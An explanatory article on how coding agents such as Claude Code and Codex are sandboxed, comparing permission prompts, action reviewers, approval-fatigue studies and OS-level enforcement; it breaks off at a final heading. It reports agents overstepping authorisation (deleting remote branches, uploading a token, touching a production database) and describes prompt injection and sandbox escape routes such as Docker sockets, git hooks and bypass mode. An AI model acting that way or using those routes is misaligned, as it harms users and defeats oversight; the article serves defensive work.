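# Sandboxing coding agents so that they can work unsupervised

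## What is a sandbox for a coding agent, and what is it meant to prevent?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files and running commands, until it finishes a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files a program can read or change and which network addresses it can reach, whatever the program tries. Developers put coding agents in sandboxes so that the agents can work alone for longer. If an agent can access only a small part of a machine, a person doesn't have to approve every command it runs.

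### The agent's loop, and whose access it uses

A language model can only produce text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the model's tool calls (structured requests such as "run this command" or "read this file") and enforces permissions. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey by Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), uses it for the whole software layer, including sandboxes, that turns a model into an agent.

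Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a developer asks Claude to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which lists three failures. The model then requests the contents of `auth.ts` and the matching test file, and the harness returns them. Next, the model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and a second run of the tests, and all three pass. Finally, the model replies in plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

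Codex runs on the same cycle. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that the harness appends each command's output to the text the model has already received, then queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When a rule or a person blocks a tool call, the session continues, and the model receives a rejection message in place of the output. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

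The `npm test` command in this example is usually harmless, but it runs whatever the project's configuration specifies, including code from any outside packages that the tests load. On a developer's own machine, with no sandbox, the harness starts the command as an ordinary process under the developer's account, and the operating system lets it do everything the developer may do. It can read private files in unrelated folders, use saved passwords, delete photographs, or connect to any server on the internet. None of this requires a flaw in the software, because operating systems have long given programs the permissions of the user who starts them.

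Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude can do anything the user can do from the command line. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, explains that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so a shell command the user has approved can reach protected university data or authentication keys on the same computer.

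### What changes inside a sandbox

A sandbox reduces that inherited access. Its main file rule limits the agent's writes to the workspace, which is the project directory. Its network rule restricts egress, meaning traffic that leaves the sandbox, usually through an allowlist, a list of the only permitted destinations.

In Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, commands can by default write only inside the workspace, read the whole computer except for certain denied directories, and connect only to approved domains, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The operating system enforces the file limits on each command and on every program the command starts.

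Suppose one of the packages that the tests load in the `auth.ts` job contains malicious code that nobody has noticed. The tests still run and the edit still goes through, because both stay inside the workspace. If the malicious code tries to alter the developer's shell startup file so that it runs again at the next login, the operating system blocks the write. If it tries to send data to an unapproved server, the connection fails and Claude Code asks the user about the new domain.

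A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. Without a network limit, a compromised agent could send out sensitive files such as SSH keys, which log their owner in to other machines. Without a file limit, it could tamper with the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access. The network limit is especially important in Claude Code, where commands can read many private files by default. Unless the user has denied those reads, only the network limit prevents a command from sending out the files' contents.

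A sandboxed agent may still have tools that run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, but not its file-editing tools or any connected tool servers. Bolin describes a similar division in Codex, where the sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

### Three sources of harm

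Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists four reasons an agent can do damage. In the first two, overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the agent is trying to help and gets it wrong.

These cases have the most evidence from everyday use. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a production database. In another case, a user told the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the jobs on the cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Each action looks like sensible problem-solving that went one step beyond what the user had authorised, so there is no hostile reasoning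 to detect.

Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. This works because the harness feeds the output of every tool into the same stream of text from which the model takes its instructions. A stranger who can get a sentence into a web page or bug report that the agent will read has a chance of steering it. The software developer Simon Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as two separate safety problems and worries more about injection. That seems right for anyone whose agent reads material from outside, because an attacker acts deliberately and can study the defences and try again.

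Another risk is a misaligned model, meaning an agent that pursues a goal of its own against its instructions. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. That is a developer's report on its own models at one date, so it doesn't establish how later or other models will behave.

A sandbox restricts confused, hijacked and disobedient agents in the same way, because it limits effects and does not judge intent. When a program tries to write to a forbidden file, the operating system checks the path against the rules, whatever the program's reason for writing there. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, which documents the feature in Codex, explains that the user relies on enforced limits rather than only on the agent's intentions.

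A sandbox applies its rules whether or not an action is harmful. It will block a harmless download from an address that isn't on the allowed list, and it will allow a disastrous action that the rules permit, such as deleting every source file in the workspace. If the agent needs to send its work to the team's repository, the network rules have to allow that repository's address, and a rule that checks only the address can't tell an upload from the deletion of a remote branch. A sandbox does reduce the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

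A sandbox gives stronger assurance against honest mistakes than against an attacker's text or a model with aims of its own. An agent that makes a mistake runs into the boundary by accident and stops there, but one that is following an attacker's instructions or pursuing its own aims may look for gaps.

### Permission and isolation

Permissions determine whether a coding agent may take an action, while sandboxing limits what the action can touch once it is running. Developers often speak of the two as if they were the same. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* separates them in this way, and OpenAI does the same for Codex, where the sandbox sets the technical boundary and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing it.

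The most familiar permission control is the permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before it runs. Its weakness is that the person must decide from the command alone, such as `npm test`, before any of the code behind it has executed. Isolation takes effect when the running program tries to open a file or a connection, regardless of how harmless the command looked.

Because the two controls are independent, a user can switch either on or off without the other.

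| | Sandbox on | Sandbox off |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts on** | A person approves commands, and each approved command still runs within limits. Claude Code: the sandbox's "regular permissions" mode. Codex: `workspace-write` with the `untrusted` policy. | A person approves commands, and each approved command runs with the user's full access. Claude Code: manual mode with no sandbox. Codex: `danger-full-access` with `untrusted`. |
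| **Prompts off** | Commands run without approval but within limits. Claude Code: the sandbox's "auto-allow" mode. Codex: `workspace-write` with the `never` policy. | Commands run without approval and with the user's full access. Claude Code: `bypassPermissions` on an ordinary machine. Codex: Full Access. |

With prompts on and no sandbox, protection depends entirely on the person's attention, which fades after the first few dozen requests. Using both gives the tightest control, but someone has to sit at the keyboard to answer the prompts. An unattended run, in which no person watches or approves actions as they happen, therefore needs the prompts off and has to rely on the sandbox for protection.

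Most real settings combine the approaches in the table. For local work, Codex usually lets commands run freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval only when the agent needs to go beyond it. Claude Code's auto-allow mode likewise asks for approval when a command can't run inside the sandbox, and it still asks before commands that would delete critical system directories.

The bottom right cell is the dangerous one. Bypass mode turns off permission prompts, but its effect on the sandbox differs between the two products. Codex's Full Access also removes the sandbox. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` affects only prompts (and a few kinds of action still need approval), so a user can pair it with an outer boundary. Anthropic tells users always to do this by running such sessions inside a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that encloses the whole Claude Code process. The built-in sandbox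 for shell commands is not enough because it doesn't cover the other tools.

An action reviewer is a newer kind of permission control, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. In Claude Code it is called auto mode, and in Codex it is called Auto-review. The reviewer is meant to judge intent by comparing each action with what the user asked for. It can be mistaken for isolation, but a command it allows can still reach whatever the surrounding environment permits.

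### Older ideas behind the sandbox

Computer scientists worked out most of this reasoning half a century ago, for borrowed programs and shared mainframes. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not leak the data to its owner. He observed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, rather than a property of the program, and that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. This is why child processes inherit the limits of a modern sandbox. Lampson also noted that a confined program may still fail to perform as advertised, and he saw no general technical remedy except certifying the program. Two years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of least privilege,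 that every program and user should operate with only the access the job requires. A coding agent started under a developer's full account violates this principle because it gets all of the developer's access, whatever the job requires. Their glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgment before access, which describes a permission prompt well.

### From asking at each step to deciding in advance

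The first widely used coding agents relied on permission prompts. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that Claude Code was read-only by default and asked before it changed a file or ran most commands, with exceptions for a few safe ones such as `echo`. That month the company released a sandbox for shell commands and presented it as a replacement for many of these prompts. The user defines the limits once, and commands that stay within them run without a prompt. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%, though that figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. OpenAI's Codex follows the same design and applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode.

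In 2026 Anthropic also changed how Claude Code handles permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, with the action reviewer replacing the permission prompt. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. This change has happened alongside the move to sandboxing, which sets the limits of access before a session starts. Auto mode still decides on each action separately, but it does so under rules written beforehand and without a person approving each one.

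According to figures Anthropic published with the August announcement, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking the user for approval. The company did not say how many of those sessions ran inside a container or a virtual machine, so it is unclear how many belong in the bottom left cell of the table and how many in the bottom right.

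## Does approving every step by hand keep an agent safe?

A permission prompt keeps a command from running until a person approves it, but people approve almost everything. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, about six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Prompts are probably more useful when they are rare and the decision is serious, though researchers have barely tested this for coding agents.

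### Why a person's approval should help

The main argument for prompts is that the user knows things the agent doesn't. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, use the example of deleting every `.tmp` file in a project directory. Whether this is safe depends on the project's layout and how its owner works, which the owner may not have mentioned when setting the task. When prompted, the owner can approve or reject the deletion with one keystroke. They argue that a more capable model wouldn't solve this kind of problem, because the information is missing from its instructions.

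Prompts also come before the action, when the user can still stop it. This matters little for an edit to a source file, which version control can reverse, but a great deal for a change to a production database with no backup. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after an irreversible action is only notifying its user.

People who approve every step by hand catch real mistakes. Anthropic built a test set of 52 real overeager actions partly from sessions in which an employee had refused the agent's request. In March 2026, the company conceded that its action reviewer is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

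Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice. In April 2026, they found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during a run, and that none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This evidence is already dated, since Claude Code now starts in auto mode on several plans. Their point about the user's knowledge still stands, but that knowledge only helps if the user reads the request, and Wang and colleagues doubt that users do. They say a single task, such as refactoring a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts, and that users who see so many tend to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue.

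### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

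The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's action reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
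| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The overlap matters because a weak check can still be useful if it catches what another check misses. The reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people stopped only 6 of them, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. People stopped 137 of those 937, about 15%, so the commands that got past the reviewer seem to have been harder for people too.

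The reviewer has its own misses. As Willison pointed out, 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through under auto mode.

Anthropic also found that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier people or had different work to do.

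Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low total, even if it explains the whole decline. Early in a session, testers already approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that anything the agent proposed was routine.

### How far the result carries over to real work

Anthropic sells the alternative that did better in the study, and it published the study in the announcement that made that alternative the default. The gap is very large, so the results shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but someone with no product to promote should run the same test.

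The setting probably made Anthropic's testers less careful, because none of their own files or passwords were at risk and refusing a command could only slow down the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission request in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

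The announcement also doesn't report how often the people or Anthropic's reviewer blocked harmless commands in the study. A reviewer that blocked every command would stop 100% of the dangerous ones but be useless. In a separate test in March, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it isn't blocking everything. But the published figures don't show whether the 143 refusals came from people who recognised the danger or from people who often refused commands.

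Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports a much higher refusal rate in a preregistered experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task needed.

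Several things made this easier than approving shell commands. Each request described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, so fatigue had little time to build up. More than a third of the requests were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many ordinary ones. Participants had also answered questions about spending, deleting and private data just before starting.

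So the 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention. Still, a developer's day is more like Anthropic's test, with its technical commands, long sessions and rare dangers, though what the developer stands to lose is very different.

### What users do with prompts in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. In March, Anthropic had put the share at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for how to do a task. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve command prompts by reflex.

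That is plausible, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. If 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user might refuse those 5 along with 25 that are merely unhelpful. A careless user might refuse 30 harmless requests and approve all 5 dangerous ones. Both would have an approval rate of 97%.

The approval rate could be high even with perfect attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 needed approval because they went outside the sandbox. The action reviewer approved 713 of the 720. If most of those decisions were right, an attentive person would have approved about 99% too. The comparison with plans has a similar weakness, since people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring a different design.

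Users' settings are better evidence. An allow-rule is a saved setting that lets matching commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually written at least one for shell commands. Some rules are narrow and sensible, such as one for a code formatter. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for a whole programming language, such as every command that starts with `python`. A Python program can do almost anything the user can do, so such a rule permits nearly as much as turning prompts off.

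Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did. The share of users with hand-written rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

With a rule like this, the user approves programs before they are written, so the approval can't reflect a judgment about each one. Other users go further. About 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, though some may have done so inside a container or a virtual machine.

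Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, where a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python`. In Codex, such a rule also lets those commands run outside the sandbox. Other frustrated users switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox altogether. Frequent prompts can therefore reduce people's protection.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI offers an action reviewer to remedy this problem. Researchers with no such product have noticed the problem too. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from the two companies and found that they often make users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that users can neither see into nor control. Users may adopt broad rules partly because they have no convenient option in between.

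### What developers say about their own approvals

Developers outside the two companies describe much the same behaviour. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate because the data are self-reported. One of the 18 practitioners they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

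In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action and found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was lower for each single kind, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Carelessness and ignorance don't explain the survey's results well. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions without a close look as those who didn't (61% against 67%, a difference that could be due to chance). Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how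 long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less care than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make developers careless. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and see more prompts, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for that. Still, warning developers about the dangers seems unlikely to fix the problem. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were, however, less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without checking them, including destructive commands.

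Reading a command more closely doesn't help when the danger is in the code it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs each dangerous task with a safe twin that has the same request and the same command but calls a harmless tool. Automated approvers that judged the text blocked both versions because the text was the same. A person who sees only the command has the same problem. The paper's alternative is to run the command first, which requires a safe place to run it, and then decide whether to approve it based on the observed effects. This reduced both harm and false blocking.

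Even when people investigate an agent's work, their checks may miss the problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs while overseeing an agent, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so a user's confidence is not good evidence that oversight is working. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, rather than whether the product has an approval button.

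### Keeping prompts for rare, serious decisions

The best reason to keep some prompts is that people treat some requests more cautiously than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

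Product designers can decide the easy cases in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The rules sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

OpenAI's snapshot suggests how few questions could be left for a person to answer. The sandbox let 9,280 of the 10,000 actions run without asking anyone. The action reviewer automatically approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Three questions are few enough for a person to consider carefully, but nobody gets the chance to catch a mistake among the 713 automatic approvals.

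Asking less often may not be enough to make people decide more carefully, however. Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data before the simulated day began. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed every action by hand. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. But the two groups didn't see exactly the same requests, and the session was too short to show much benefit from avoiding fatigue.

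The wording of the prompt and the default answer also matter. Wang and colleagues point to browser security warnings, which most people once ignored. Researchers improved the warnings by simplifying the language, making the safe choice the default, and showing fewer of them. A good prompt from a coding agent would explain that a command will delete customer records from the production database and that no backup exists, because the user can't judge the risk from a script's name alone.

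People can also interrupt an agent without waiting for it to ask for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's usage data, in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interruptions are mainly useful for steering. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, so it can't protect an unattended run.

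Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice fits the evidence fairly well, because such changes should be uncommon, the damage may be permanent, and the user often knows something about the system that the agent and its reviewer don't.

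## How does a sandbox confine commands on a developer's own machine?

When a coding agent asks to run a command, the harness starts the command under restrictions that the operating system enforces. The command can usually read most files on the computer, but it can write only to the workspace and temporary folders, and it can connect only to servers the user has allowed, if any. Codex sandboxes commands by default, whereas Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on.

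### One command, from request to result

Suppose a developer is using Claude Code on a Linux laptop, with the sandbox on in auto-allow mode. The agent fixing `auth.ts` has written code that needs a package the project lacks. It requests one command line, `npm install jose && npm test`, which downloads a package for handling login tokens and then runs the tests.

The harness first checks the command's text against the user's permission rules. If a rule forbids the command, the harness blocks it. Otherwise, the harness doesn't ask the user for approval, because the command will run inside the sandbox.

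The harness then turns its settings into a policy that lists the paths the command may write to, the paths it may not read, and the domains it may reach. Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges the user's entries with those from the project and the organisation. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also generates its policy at runtime.

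Next, the harness starts the command with the policy already in force. Every program that the command starts inherits the same limits, including npm, any install script that npm runs from the package, and the programs that the test runner starts later. NVIDIA points out that the harness can't enforce these limits by itself, because it can inspect a tool call before it runs but not the programs that the command then starts.

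To download the package, npm has to contact `registry.npmjs.org`. On Linux, the sandboxed command can't connect to the network directly. It can only reach a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, and environment variables direct npm to it. The proxy compares the hostname with the allowlist, which starts empty, so the connection waits while Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow the domain. If the developer agrees, the proxy looks up the domain's address, checks that it doesn't lead back to the developer's own machine, and passes the traffic on. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it doesn't check what requests contain.

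npm writes the package into `node_modules`, a folder inside the workspace, and these writes succeed. But suppose the install script also tries to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file in the developer's home folder that runs whenever a new terminal opens. The operating system blocks the write, and the script gets an error. The installation may stop there or carry on, depending on how the script handles errors, but `.bashrc` stays as it was.

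Finally, the harness returns the output to the model. If the proxy has refused a connection, the result includes the blocked host's name, so the model can tell a blocked connection from a broken one. When Cursor's developers compared agents with and without a sandbox on an internal benchmark, the sandboxed agents often retried the same blocked command. The developers then changed the harness to identify the restriction responsible and, in some cases, suggest an escalation request, which asks for permission to do something the sandbox doesn't allow. Haugland reports that agents recovered far better after this change.

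Under Codex's defaults, the same command would stop earlier. Commands have no network access, so Codex would need approval to install the package.

### How macOS and Linux enforce the limits

On macOS, all these products use Seatbelt, a sandboxing feature built into the operating system. The harness writes a profile, which is a set of rules such as "deny writes to anything in `.git/hooks`", and starts the command under it with the `sandbox-exec` utility. macOS applies the profile to the command and any processes it starts.

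Cursor's developers considered three alternatives to Seatbelt. Apple's App Sandbox, designed for the Mac App Store, would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines were too slow to start and used too much memory. Seatbelt itself has been deprecated since 2016, and Apple could in principle remove it, though Chrome relies on it too.

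Linux offers several separate tools, and each product combines them differently.

Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the machine, in which the disk can be read-only except for the workspace and the network can be missing. It relies on namespaces, a Linux kernel feature that can give processes different files and network connections from one another. Containers use namespaces too, but a command under bubblewrap works directly on the developer's own files.

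Landlock restricts a program's access to files without changing its view of the file system. The program uses Landlock to give up access to certain files, for itself and every program it starts, and none of them can get that access back.

Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to do things like open a file or a network connection. It can block whole kinds of request, such as all requests to open a connection. But it can't easily check which file a request is for, so it can't replace the file rules of bubblewrap or Landlock. In Claude Code, an optional seccomp filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

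On Linux, Claude Code and Zed, a code editor with an agent, use bubblewrap. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly, because its developers found no open-source tool that supported `.cursorignore`, a list of files the user wants to hide from the agent. Cursor covers each of those files with a copy that sandboxed commands can't read or change. Finding these files is the slowest part of its Linux sandbox.

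Codex also used Landlock and seccomp in 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). It now uses bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock available as a fallback, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

### How Codex does it on Windows

Windows has no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox. Cursor and Zed run their Linux sandboxes inside WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows, and Claude Code users can do the same.

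OpenAI built a native sandbox instead. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, writes that before it existed, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. He looked at three existing Windows features, and none was suitable:

- AppContainer confines apps that know in advance what they will need. A coding agent may run any shell, compiler or package manager.
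- Windows Sandbox opens a disposable virtual desktop, which is separate from the developer's real files and tools. Home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted programs from changing more trusted files. To let Codex write to the workspace, the developer would have had to open it to every program with low trust.

The first version of the Codex sandbox used Windows file permissions. Windows gives each user and group a security identifier, and each file has a list of the identifiers that may change it. OpenAI created a new identifier that belongs to no real user and gave it write access to the workspace. Codex then ran commands with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check each write twice. The user's account must have permission to write to the file, and so must at least one identifier on a short list attached to the token. Both checks pass in the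 workspace because the new identifier is on that list. In the developer's other folders, normally only the user's account has permission, so the write fails.

That short list also includes Everyone, a built-in Windows group, so a folder that Everyone can write to stays writable from inside the sandbox. Codex may warn about such folders, and OpenAI's *Windows* advises users to tighten the folders' permissions.

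The network limit was much weaker. Codex set environment variables that sent the traffic of common tools to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables. A firewall rule would be enforceable, but Windows Firewall can't apply a rule to a restricted token. It could apply one to the developer's account, but that would also block the developer's own programs.

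The current version therefore creates two extra accounts on the machine. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from one but not the other. Codex runs each command under one of these accounts, still with a write-restricted token. The new accounts don't automatically have read access to the developer's files, so the setup has to grant it.

All of this needs an administrator's approval during setup, which some companies don't allow on their laptops. In that case, Codex falls back to the first version, which has weaker network protection.

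### Why file and network limits depend on each other

Claude Code and Codex let commands read almost any file by default, because compilers and language runtimes are installed in many places outside the workspace. The network limit therefore has to stop commands from sending private files off the machine.

The network limit depends in turn on the file limit, because it applies only to programs inside the sandbox. A command that can write anywhere could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access, or alter that program's settings file. Claude Code lets users turn off the file limit and keep the network allowlist. Anthropic warns that commands could then widen their own access, and advises using this setting only for workloads the user trusts not to do so.

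Sandboxes also keep certain paths inside the writable workspace read-only, because other programs automatically run some of the files there. Git, the version control system, can run scripts called hooks at moments such as just before a commit. If an agent could write a hook, the hook would run with the developer's full access the next time the developer committed from an ordinary terminal.

Codex and Zed make the whole `.git` folder read-only. Because of hooks, Zed's agent can't request write access to `.git`, though it can request other extra privileges. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside `.git`, along with its own settings and several other files. This narrower rule is more convenient because committing requires writing to `.git`. An agent in Claude Code can commit from inside the sandbox, while one in Codex has to go outside it.

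Protected paths can't cover every file that someone might later run. Build scripts and source code eventually run outside the sandbox too, and the agent's job is to edit them. OpenAI therefore tells users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive.

A command could also get around the sandbox by sending a request to a program already running outside it. For example, access to the control socket of Docker, which runs containers, amounts to access to the whole machine. Codex blocks connections to such sockets by default, and so does Claude Code on macOS. On Linux and WSL2, Claude Code blocks them only if the user has installed the optional seccomp filter.

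### The defaults compared

The table below gives the defaults for Claude Code in October 2026 and for Codex in mid-2026. Most of the Codex settings come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox on from the start** | No; the user turns it on with `/sandbox` | Yes |
| **Reading** | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | Almost the whole computer |
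| **Writing** | The workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added | The workspace, including temporary folders such as `/tmp` |
| **Network** | Through a proxy with an empty allowlist; new domains need approval | Off |
| **Protected paths in the workspace** | Claude Code's own settings, `.vscode`, `.idea`, shell startup files, Git's hooks and configuration | `.git`, `.codex`, `.agents` |
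| **If the sandbox can't start** | Commands run without it | Codex refuses commands when it can't enforce the limits; on Windows it can fall back to a weaker sandbox |
| **What runs outside it** | File and web tools, hooks, connected tool servers | Connected tool servers, app connectors, browser and computer control, commands approved to run outside |

Codex has safer defaults than Claude Code. It sandboxes commands by default, and in a folder without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo, it recommends read-only mode. Claude Code users have no sandbox unless they run `/sandbox`. Even then, if the sandbox is unavailable, for example because a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap, Claude Code runs commands without it. Setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead.

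Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by having Claude try to create a file in the home folder. Typing the command into Claude Code directly doesn't test the sandbox, because commands the developer types usually run outside it.

Codex's behaviour when its sandbox fails seems to have changed recently. In July, OpenAI's documentation said that Codex would not run commands on macOS if the sandbox failed, but had several fallbacks on Linux and Windows. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent blog post from the end of August, reports that version 0.150.0 made the Linux and Windows sandboxes fail closed, so commands shouldn't run if the sandbox can't. It also reports that version 0.149.0 retired the `untrusted` policy, under which Codex asked before running any command outside a trusted set. Both behaviours may therefore depend on the installed version.

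Claude Code's network default is more flexible than Codex's, since a user can approve one domain and keep the rest blocked. Codex also offers a filtering proxy, but the user has to turn it on separately. Turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. Codex's web search is separate from its commands' network access and by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so an agent can search while its commands stay offline.

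Claude Code's bypass mode removes prompts and also weakens the sandbox. In that mode, sandboxed commands can connect to domains that aren't on the allowlist, and Claude can rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking. To prevent both during an unattended run, a developer has to turn on `strictAllowlist` and set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Even then, the file and web tools remain outside the sandbox.

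Neither product hides saved passwords by default, so the user has to do that too. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, but users can deny access to particular files or block most reads outside the workspace. They can also mask a credential, so that a sandboxed command gets only a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to hosts the user has chosen. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, and this decryption is still experimental. In Codex, a permission profile (a named set of file and network rules) can make particular files unreadable.

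### How many interruptions a sandbox saves

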